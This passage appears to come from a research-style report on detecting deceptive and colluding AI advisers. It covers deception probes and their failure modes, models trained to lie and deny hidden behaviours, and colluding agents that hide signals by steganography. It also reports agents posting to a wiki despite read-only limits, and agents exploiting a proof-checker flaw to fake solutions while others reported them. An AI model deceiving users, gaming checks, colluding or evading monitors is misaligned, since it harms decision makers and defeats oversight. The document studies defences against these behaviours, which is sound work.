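| Answer | Internal state h | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 3) | −4.5 |
| Honest | (2, 3) | −0.5 |
| Deceptive | (3, 1) | 3.5 |
| Deceptive | (3, 3) | 1.5 |

One of the simplest ways to find the weights is to subtract the honest average from the deceptive average. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this method as a baseline. Here the deceptive average is (3, 2) and the honest average is (1, 3), so w = (2, −1). Setting b to −1.5 puts a score of 0 halfway between the two averages. The last answer then scores 2 × 3 − 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

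With a threshold of 0, the probe classifies all four answers correctly. But a new honest answer with the state (2.4, 3) would score 0.3 and raise a false alarm. A threshold of 1 would prevent this and still catch both deceptive answers, but it would miss a lie that scored 0.8. Researchers often choose a threshold that only 1% of ordinary, harmless conversations exceed.

The probe responds to whatever separates the two sets of answers, which may not be deception, so what it detects depends on how the researchers chose and labelled those answers. Labelling is especially difficult when it depends on intent, a problem discussed further in the section on how accurate a detector must be. The probes discussed here read one model at a time. The next section considers reading several advisers together.

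### The early results and what became of them

In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported very good results for linear probes. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the beginning of a statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". They left off the end so that the probe couldn't just learn whether the statement was true. The honest and deceptive examples differed only in the instruction.

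The resulting probe scored AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on safety tests. In a test with role-play, it reportedly caught 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual pieces of text, instead of one average score for each answer as the paper described. When this was corrected, the detection rate in the role-play test fell to 73.2%.

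Natarajan and colleagues then tried the same method on ten collections of deceptive and honest answers, with the model Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC was 0.984 on a collection of straightforward lies that the model was told to tell. It was 0.374, which is worse than guessing, on a collection in which the model was under pressure to contradict facts it had learned.

The activations did contain information that separated the honest answers from the deceptive ones. For each collection, the researchers trained a new probe on one part and tested it on the rest. The probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. These scores probably overstate how well the probes detect deception, because a probe trained this way can rely on incidental features of its collection. But they suggest that the main difficulty is finding a probe that works across different kinds of lies.

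The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, exaggeration and concealment. The original probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over the ten collections, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the specialised probes for each collection raised the average to 0.797.

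That last figure overstates how well the probes work, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how well it did. They also created artificial tests in which they knew the kind of deception in advance, and the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. To use a matching probe, the hospital would have to decide beforehand whether it was more worried about exaggerated claims or concealed recalls, and a supplier could deceive it in both ways. Even the best specialised probe reached only 0.697 on the collection where the original did worst.

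### When a probe learns the role instead of the lie

In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the original probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

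In the two-number example, suppose the first number in h measures how strongly the model is playing a salesperson, and all the deceptive training answers came from salespeople. The probe would then give this number a large positive weight. An honest salesperson with the state (3, 3) would get a score of 1.5, the same as one of the liars. The fifth adviser could set off an alarm this way even while telling the buyer about the recall.

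Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the early 2025 probes on honest answers that resembled deceptive ones. The probes often mistook sarcasm, recitation, translation and answers given in an assumed persona for deception. A monitor with this fault would cause problems in a hospital, where a buyer might ask an adviser to translate a supplier's brochure or summarise its sales pitch.

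*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detected instructions to deceive, whether or not the model then deceived anyone. If an intruder told the engineers' adviser to mislead the buyer, such a probe might raise an alarm before the adviser gave a false answer, but it would not show which of the adviser's later statements were false. The study also found that probes trained on plain examples learned shortcuts based on writing style, and that adding examples in four different styles made them work on styles they hadn't seen.

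A poor choice of examples can also make it seem that a model no longer represents the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model has access to the value of a setting, either 0 or 1, and is supposed to tell an ally the correct value and a rival the wrong one. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test, then fitted a probe to read the true value from the model's activations.

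This probe was fitted only on conversations with allies, and its AUROC on conversations with rivals was 0.006, which means it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true value is always the value the model is supposed to report to allies, so the first probe could have learned either one. The two values are opposites in conversations with rivals, so a probe that had learned the value the model is supposed to report would be wrong every time.

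The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and the model's instructions stated the value, so the probe may just have read a stored copy of it. But Jayabahu shows that a score far below 0.5 doesn't prove that a model has stopped representing the truth. In a related test, two probes were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. If the hospital tested a probe only on an adviser's honest answers, it couldn't tell which of these two it had.

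### Models trained to lie

Most of these results come from models instructed to deceive. To test detectors on lies that come from training, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models. Each had one of seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing academic citations or deliberately doing badly at mathematics in English, and denied it when asked.

It is hard to show that such a model is lying, because training might have taught it to recite a denial without believing that the denial is false. Some of the models assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's sex. To check that this assumption was more than a memorised reply, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on it indirectly. For example, one model used the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. Across such tasks, the two versions of the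 model acted on the assumption 60% and 78% of the time.

The detectors did much worse on these models than on models with instructions to lie:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe following the early 2025 recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

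The judge that read the reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the model's reasoning showed that it knew the truth, which gave this judge an advantage. The test would have excluded a model that didn't write about its hidden behaviour.

The two probes failed partly because of their thresholds. With an AUROC of 0.75, they could still partly separate lies from honest answers. But the researchers had set the thresholds on ordinary conversations, which didn't suit questions about hidden behaviour. At its threshold, the first probe was barely better than guessing. A hospital would face this problem whenever it used a probe on a new kind of question, and it could correct the threshold only if it already had examples of lies and honest answers to questions of that kind.

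### Probes trained on a wider range of lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, attribute many of the earlier failures to narrow training data and overly simple probes. They assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds and built probes that combine activations from several of the model's layers and across many words of the conversation. They limited the target to statements that the model believes are false.

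Their method also uses a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The researchers insert the answer "Yes" and record the probe's score, then do the same with "No". Comparing the two scores cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both, such as the role the model is playing.

On SHADE-Arena, the collection of covert office sabotage that people judged poorly in the study by Xu and colleagues, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977. The gap was wider at a false alarm rate of 1%. For one large model, the best probe's detection rate on steps after sabotage had begun was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor using the language model Kimi K3. The probe also cost far less to run.

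The probe had an advantage because the agent had written orders to carry out the sabotage. The monitor couldn't see those orders, but they could affect the activations that the probe read. The researchers partly guarded against this by counting the agent's steps before the sabotage as honest. They also chose the thresholds on the test data, so a hospital should expect fewer detections or more false alarms.

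Hollinsworth and colleagues also retested seven of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues and added one of their own. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a hidden belief about the user's sex, and 0.63 for the model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The researchers argue that this last model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Even if they are right, an adviser can harm a buyer through a bias it is unaware of.

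A much simpler method did as well as the probe on these eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. The median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A model that denies lying may still give the admission a higher probability when it has lied than when it hasn't. The hospital could run this test without access to activations if the provider revealed the probabilities.

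The researchers trained a model to behave much like a supplier's adviser. It steered business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so, but behaved normally for users with free accounts. The probe separated the model's false denials to business customers from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997, and caught 94% of the false denials with a false alarm rate of 2%.

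When a user with a free account asked the same model whether it had this goal, the model again denied it, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. The researchers suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no such goal. So an inspector who tested the fifth adviser through a trial account might find nothing, even with full access to its activations and a good probe. The inspector would have to pose as a hospital about to buy pumps.

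A probe for knowing falsehoods also can't detect misinformation that the adviser believes, such as a failure rate from a doctored website. And Hollinsworth and colleagues don't aim to detect true but misleading statements, such as the fifth adviser's claim that the supplier has recalled no pumps this year. Someone with access could ask the adviser "Have you told the buyer about every recall you know of?" and insert the answer "Yes", which would turn the omission into a false statement that the probe might detect. In the sabotage tests, researchers similarly asked agents whether they had done anything the user hadn't requested, but nobody in these studies tried this on an adviser's omissions.

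## What changes when several advisers deceive together?

Most ways of catching a deceptive adviser rely on the other advisers being honest, so they can fail when advisers collude, meaning that they covertly coordinate against the decision maker's interests. For example, one method predicts the fifth adviser's answer from the answers of advisers that usually correlate with it. If the engineers' adviser, which is one of these, tells the same lie, the prediction moves towards the lie and the method stops working. With only five advisers, two colluders are enough to do serious damage.

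### What a majority vote loses

Suppose the buyer has narrowed the choice to two pumps, one of them the supplier's, and will buy whichever gets more of the five advisers' votes. Each honest adviser picks the better pump 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If all five are honest, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

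10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four advisers are right.

Suppose the supplier's pump is the worse one and the fifth adviser votes for it on purpose. At least three of the other four must then be right, and the probability of that is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or 0.82. If the nursing adviser joins the fifth, the remaining three must all be right, and the probability falls to 0.8³, or 0.51.

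| Advisers that always back the supplier's pump | Majority right when that pump is worse | Majority right when it is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 82% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When the supplier's pump is worse, the first deceiver lowers the buyer's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the second lowers it by another 31. The buyer would then do better to ask only the finance adviser, which is right 80% of the time.

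In the average column, each pump is equally likely to be the better one. With two deceivers, the vote is right 75% of the time. Excluding one would raise this to 82%, if the buyer settled ties by tossing a coin, and excluding both would raise it to 90%, so it is worth looking for an accomplice after catching one deceiver.

### Honest advisers that make the same mistakes

The figure of 94% also depends on the honest advisers making independent mistakes. Suppose the finance, engineering and nursing advisers run on the same model and always give the same answer. They form a majority, so the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser. If the other two advisers are deceptive, giving the same answer makes the vote more accurate, because the three honest advisers always outvote the two liars. But an outsider who can fool one of the three, perhaps with a doctored website, can fool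 all of them and decide the vote.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took pairs of models, found the multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. They used two large public collections of results:

| Collection | Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
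|---|---|---|
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | 33% | 60% |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A hospital that bought the best model from each of three companies might therefore get models whose errors are less independent than those of weaker models. One pair of models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

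Random choice is a low baseline for how often models make the same error, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two models that both know the truth will also appear to share an error if a question's official answer is wrong. But tempting wrong answers are a real problem for a buyer who counts votes, because several advisers can choose the same one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured the effect on a vote. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote didn't identify which one. If 15 advisers were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. A buyer without test results can't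 easily tell which model is best, so they might still prefer the vote.

Shared errors also make collusion harder to recognise. If the fifth adviser and the cooperative's adviser both say that one pump in a hundred fails, they may be colluding or may have made the same honest mistake. A monitor can share the mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given them itself. It overrated models from its own company the most. The hospital should therefore at least avoid running its monitor on the same model as its advisers.

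### The limit on traitors

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how many traitors a group can tolerate when its loyal members have to agree on a plan. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. All loyal lieutenants must settle on the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. When messages are unsigned, this is possible only if the group has more than three times as many members as traitors.

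In a group of three with one traitor, a loyal member may be unable to tell who the traitor is. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant claims to have heard "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases.

Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant now has three versions of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the majority still matches the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants compare the same three orders and reach the same result.

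By this rule, a group of five can tolerate one traitor, and tolerating two would take seven members. Not all the conditions apply to the hospital:

| Condition | Does it hold for the advisers? |
|---|---|
| Several loyal parties must reach the same decision | Not when one buyer decides alone. It holds if several hospitals in the cooperative must agree on a joint order. |
| A traitor can tell different parties different things | Yes, if each hospital consults the fifth adviser privately. No, if they all read one shared record. |
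| Nobody can prove what someone else said | The hospitals can avoid this by requiring signed messages. If nobody can forge a signature, the three-to-one limit no longer applies. |
| Messages arrive unchanged, and the recipient knows who sent them | Usually, but not if another agent summarises them on the way. |
| The number of traitors stays below a known maximum | The hospital doesn't know this number. |

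The limit already allows for traitors that secretly coordinate, so collusion doesn't make it any stricter. But the limit only concerns whether loyal advisers can agree, so four loyal advisers that had all read the same doctored failure rate could follow the procedure perfectly and still agree on a false figure.

A single buyer faces a simpler requirement. If honest advisers were always right, three out of five would be enough to outvote the deceivers. If each honest adviser is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 51% of the time, as calculated above.

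### How advisers could coordinate

Colluding advisers have to settle on the same lie. Copies of one model may be able to do this without communicating, because each may reach the same conclusion from the same instructions. In the peer prediction example, two advisers that always said "faulty" got the highest possible score. Two copies trying to maximise their scores could both arrive at that policy.

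Different models would probably need a channel to coordinate their deception, and withholding one may not be enough to stop them. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to leave about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026), OpenAI agents also set up an unsanctioned channel before many of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

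Agents can also use steganography, which means hiding signals in messages that anyone may read. For example, the fifth adviser and the cooperative's adviser could agree that opening a message with a remark about delivery times means "back the supplier's pump today". A monitor reading the remark would find nothing wrong with it.

### Reading several advisers together

Hidden signals are one reason to look at activations instead of messages. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested this at the University of Oxford's Witt Lab. They built NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks in which four agents work together and some of them may be colluding. Each task was run with and without collusion:

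| Part of NARCBench | What happens | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Core | A committee discusses a case and votes between two options. The colluders first agree in private to push the worse one. The 50 cases cover 17 fields, including medicine and finance. | 100 |
| Transfer | Agents collude in six other kinds of work, such as approving sabotaged code, driving up a share price or slanting the news. | 72 |
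| Stego | In blackjack, one player counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The pair invents a new code for each of the 20 colluding games. | 40 |

A linear probe trained on Core gives each agent a suspicion score. The researchers tried five ways of combining information from the four agents. If the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1, "Peak Suspicion" takes the highest, 2.1. "Deception Split" subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 2.0 − 0.2, or 1.8.

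The two methods fail in different situations. If four honest agents discuss a fraud case, the topic might raise all their scores, to 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9. Peak Suspicion is still 2.1 and could raise a false alarm, while Deception Split drops to 0.1. But Deception Split would also be close to zero if all four agents were colluding. It also assumes that the number of colluders is known.

"Activation Alignment" measures how similar the agents' activations are, pair by pair, and averages the results, without using the suspicion scores. The idea is that an agent hiding or decoding a signal processes the same conversation differently from one that isn't. The other two methods train an additional classifier, either on several features of the scores or on the activations.

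Detection reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Core for all four open-weight models that Rose and colleagues tested. On the blackjack games, the best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00, although the probes had never been trained on blackjack. Reading the table talk worked much worse. Oxford Engineering reports that the language model Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

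Results were weaker and more variable on the Transfer tasks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best method on one large model caught 38% of the colluding runs. In the team's earlier tests with a single model, the best average AUROC on these tasks was 0.84. Activation Alignment, which had separated the blackjack games perfectly, scored only 0.54. The hospital would not know in advance how many agents were colluding or how strongly the collusion would show in each. Rose and colleagues argue that the right method depends on both, so there may be no single best one.

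Even the 38% figure is rough, because Transfer has only 36 honest runs. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have an actual false alarm rate as high as 8%.

The researchers also tried the probes on agents that nobody had told to collude. Pairs of agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion. The five methods had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have been careless rather than collusive, in which case there was no collusion for the probes to find.

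### Detecting collusion or detecting the instructions

Every colluder in the main NARCBench tests had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. Their 2,500 simulated committee discussions had three to eight agents each.

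A probe trained the same way as NARCBench's could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But when they removed the instructions from the text the model was processing, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe may have relied on an extra sentence in the refusers' instructions that recorded their refusal. Removing the instructions also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the fall.

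The buyer needs a warning before the committee decides, but NARCBench scores its committees after they have voted, when the result may reveal the colluders. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, simply flagging any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option gave an AUROC of 0.990. This rule can't be used before the vote. At that stage, a probe trained on NARCBench caught only 7% of collusion attempts with a false alarm rate of 1%.

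Mohsin and Rahman argue that monitors that read only messages can catch a limited share of attempts, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Their monitor that was given each agent's public position in every round caught 5% of attempts. But one of their language models caught 25% at the same false alarm rate by reading the same discussions. The wording of messages must therefore reveal something beyond the agents' positions, so 5% is not the limit for monitors that read only messages.

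Activations do seem to contain some information about an agent's decision. The researchers gave another group of agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to collude. Of these, 1,802 colluded and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instructions had been removed. As a monitor, the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

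In a further test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the agents, so no instructions mentioned collusion. The probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, though the probes may have detected some other effect of the training rather than collusion.

A probe that detects instructions could still be useful to the hospital. If the nursing adviser was invited to collude and refused, the hospital will want to know who invited it. However, the probe's alarm does not prove that the nursing adviser colluded.

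The larger obstacle is access. These methods compare the activations of every agent in the group, but the hospital can read at most those of its own advisers. Partial access can still help. If the fifth adviser has recruited the nursing adviser, the hospital might detect the nursing adviser's part, but it would detect nothing if the fifth adviser were colluding with the cooperative's adviser. Activation Alignment also requires the agents to run on the same model, because the numbers in one model's activations don't correspond to those in another's.

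### Can agents police one another?

Other advisers may notice deception that the hospital can't see. A Google DeepMind experiment, described in press reports in September 2026, gives some idea of how they might respond. The researchers set 100 agents, all running on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematical problems. The agents wrote proofs in a formal language so that a program could check them. Clark reports that the agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to bypass the checker would be detected and earn no credit.

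The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and report problems to the organisers. Accepted proofs went into a library that all the agents could read. In the first hour, the group solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the checker that allowed proofs of something much easier than the actual problem to pass. Others learned the trick from the library and from private messages, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems this way.

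Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, gives the breakdown:

| What the agents did | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then used the flaw | 5% |
| Objected to the cheating or reported it | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The first agent to submit an accepted proof closed that problem to everyone else, so honest agents lost problems they were still working on. The 5% who changed sides had seen false proofs accepted without penalty, and some concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff.

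Nobody had told the 24 whistleblowers to look for cheating. One found the false proofs after losing a difficult problem, warned others, filed bug reports and stopped working until the organisers put things right. Another tested the flaw, confirmed that it worked, and posted a public warning instead of using it. The whistleblowers outnumbered the 14 cheats but didn't stop them, because they couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, and nobody read their reports during the run.

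The experiment shows that agents can check each other's work and report cheating without being asked, but the conditions made this easier. Any agent could test the false proofs because they were in a shared library, and honest agents had a reason to complain because the cheats were taking their problems. By contrast, the nursing adviser can't discover last December's recall by reading the fifth adviser's message. An adviser run by a rival manufacturer would have a reason to look for a recall, but also to invent one.

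The proportions come from one run. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't show how much the share of whistleblowers varies. All the agents ran on the same model, and another model might produce many more whistleblowers or none. The press coverage doesn't include how often agents accused honest colleagues, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Because nobody acted on the whistleblowers' reports, we also don't know whether doing so would have stopped the cheating.

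Group size also matters. If the hospital had picked five of these 100 agents at random as its advisers, it would have had about a one in four chance of getting no whistleblower.

If the hospital invites its advisers to report one another, it shouldn't count accusations as votes. The fifth adviser and an accomplice could both accuse the nursing adviser, while only the nursing adviser accused the fifth. A report is more useful when it includes evidence the hospital can check, which the agent that tested the flaw was able to provide.

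Peer reporting also conflicts with keeping the advisers independent, so the hospital should ask for objections only after it has collected all five answers. Each adviser should be able to object privately, and somebody at the hospital has to read the objections before the buyer signs the contract.

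## How accurate must a detector be before its alarms are worth acting on?

Suppose the hospital's monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If one recommendation in 100 is deceptive, a recommendation that sets off the alarm has about a 15% chance of being deceptive. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much the hospital would lose by following bad advice and by discarding good advice.

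### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are deceptive and 9,900 are honest. It catches 90 of the deceptive ones and also flags 5% of the honest ones, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or 15%, are correct. If it flagged 1% of the honest ones instead, it would raise 99 false alarms, and 90 of its 189 alarms, or 48%, would be correct. Improving the detection rate helps much less. If the monitor caught all 100 deceptive recommendations but still flagged 5% of the honest ones, only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

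The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds of deception after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

The odds of deception before the alarm are 1 to 99. The detector flags 90% of deceptive cases and 5% of honest ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18, raising them to 18 to 99. Overlooking the odds before the alarm is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. The AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

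Real monitors have this problem too. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that look for false citations in research papers. If 2% of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers calls and messages from impostors. It calculates that if one interaction in 1,000 were an attack, a defence that stopped 90% of attacks and had a false alarm rate of 0.1% would be right in only 47.4% of its alarms.

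The table gives the share of alarms that are correct at different base rates. Every monitor has a detection rate of 90%, and the last column gives the share when two monitors must both sound.

| Base rate | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | Two independent monitors, each with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 77% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% | 94% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

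The hospital shouldn't use one base rate for all its advisers. The fifth adviser has a reason to mislead the buyer about the supplier's pump, so the buyer might set its base rate on that question at 20%, in which case most alarms would be right. The nursing adviser has no such reason, so the same alarm about its advice would usually be false. *Evaluating Deception* recommends calculating separate figures where base rates differ, and checking mainly the high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

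### Adding another monitor

The hospital could act only when two independent monitors both sound an alarm, each of which multiplies the odds of deception by 18. Among the 10,000 recommendations, both monitors flag 81 deceptive ones and about 25 honest ones, so 77% of the joint alarms are right. However, the hospital then catches 81% of the deceptions, down from 90% with one monitor. If it acted when either monitor sounded an alarm, it would catch 99%, but only 9% of its alarms would be right.

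These figures assume that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that both monitors mistake translated sales brochures for deception, and that these make up 2% of honest answers. The brochures alone would produce 198 joint false alarms. The monitors' other mistakes would coincide about nine times, so only 81 of 288 joint alarms, or 28%, would be correct. If the monitors made all the same mistakes, the share would be 15%, the same as with one monitor.

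Language models used as monitors may well share weaknesses, because they learn from much of the same text. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, found that when one of two models didn't know the answer to a trivia question, the other didn't know it either about 96% of the time, compared with a usual rate of about 23%. Two monitors that check claims against their own knowledge could therefore both accept the same false claim about a failure rate. Either would be better paired with a monitor that reads the service records than with the other.

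Combining monitors can make their alarms less reliable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) studied a program that combined several detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the program's alarms would be correct, compared with 57% for one of the detectors used alone, because the program's false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

### When to discard the advice

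Let p be the probability that the advice is deceptive, given the alarm. Let L be the loss the buyer avoids by discarding deceptive advice, and B the benefit the buyer gives up by discarding honest advice. On average, discarding is better when

pL > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B/(B + L).

Suppose honest advice would lead the hospital to a pump worth £10,000 more to it than the one it would choose without advice, and deceptive advice would lead it to one worth £100,000 less. The loss is ten times the benefit, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. An alarm that is right 15% of the time is therefore worth acting on. On average, discarding the advice saves £15,000 (15% of £100,000) and gives up £8,500 (85% of £10,000).

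If deceptive advice would cost only £20,000, the threshold is a third. Discarding the flagged advice would then save an average of £3,000 but give up £8,500, so the buyer should keep it.

Combining this rule with the odds formula shows how accurate the monitor must be. An alarm justifies discarding the advice when

detection rate / false alarm rate > (honest cases / deceptive cases) × (B / L).

If one case in 100 is deceptive, the right-hand side is 9.9 for the first purchase, where the loss is ten times the benefit, and 49.5 for the second, where the loss is twice the benefit. A monitor that catches 90% of deceptions therefore needs a false alarm rate below 9% for the first purchase and below 1.8% for the second.

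The rule also offers a way to choose the threshold at which a monitor sounds. Suppose a lenient threshold gives a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, while a strict one gives 70% and 0.5%. If the hospital discards everything the monitor flags, and honest advice is still worth £10,000, its average gain per recommendation compared with having no monitor is:

| Loss from deceptive advice | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
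|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | −£315 | +£91 |
| £100,000 | +£405 | +£651 |
| £1,000,000 | +£8,505 | +£6,951 |

The lenient threshold is better only when deception is very costly, and for the cheapest purchase it is worse than no monitor.

The absence of an alarm can matter more than an alarm. Suppose the base rate of deception in the fifth adviser's advice on the supplier's pump is 20%. That exceeds the 9% threshold, so without a monitor, the buyer should discard the advice. If a monitor checks the advice and raises no alarm, the probability of deception falls to 2.6%, and the advice becomes worth following. This works only if the monitor can catch the kind of deception the buyer fears. For example, the lack of an alarm from a fact-checker is almost no evidence about whether the adviser has left out a recall.

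Both L and B depend on what the buyer would otherwise do. If the other four advisers already recommend the same pump, discarding the fifth adviser's advice changes nothing. The benefit given up can be substantial. Robinson and colleagues' harness lowered its programs' success rate by 17 percentage points when the adviser was helpful. The buyer must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the 20% base rate already reflects the supplier's motive, and the monitor raised the alarm because of that motive, the alarm gives no reason to raise the estimate above 20%.

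### Labels for something nobody can see

The analysis so far assumes that the hospital knows the monitor's detection and false alarm rates. It can measure these only on cases already labelled as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack cases they can label with confidence, at least for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. They describe three reasons why an answer that looks deceptive may not be.

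An adviser may mislead through a learned reflex. A dog that whines by the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. One could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, the fifth adviser might leave out recalls because training rewarded cheerful answers. The buyer loses as much whether the omission is a reflex or a strategy, so the hospital may want its monitor to flag both. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception because developers can measure and train away a visible habit, whereas a strategic deceiver might adapt to avoid their checks.

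The model may also be playing a part, and if it thinks it is writing fiction, it may not be trying to fool anyone. In a widely used test called MASK, one set of instructions makes the model a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel and described its own posture. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write instructions like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

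Finally, the instructions may change what the model believes. Researchers often ask a model a question in a neutral setting, ask again under pressure, and count a changed answer as a lie. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think its belief about itself had probably changed. Similarly, a supplier's adviser whose instructions describe the pump as the safest on the market may believe that it is.

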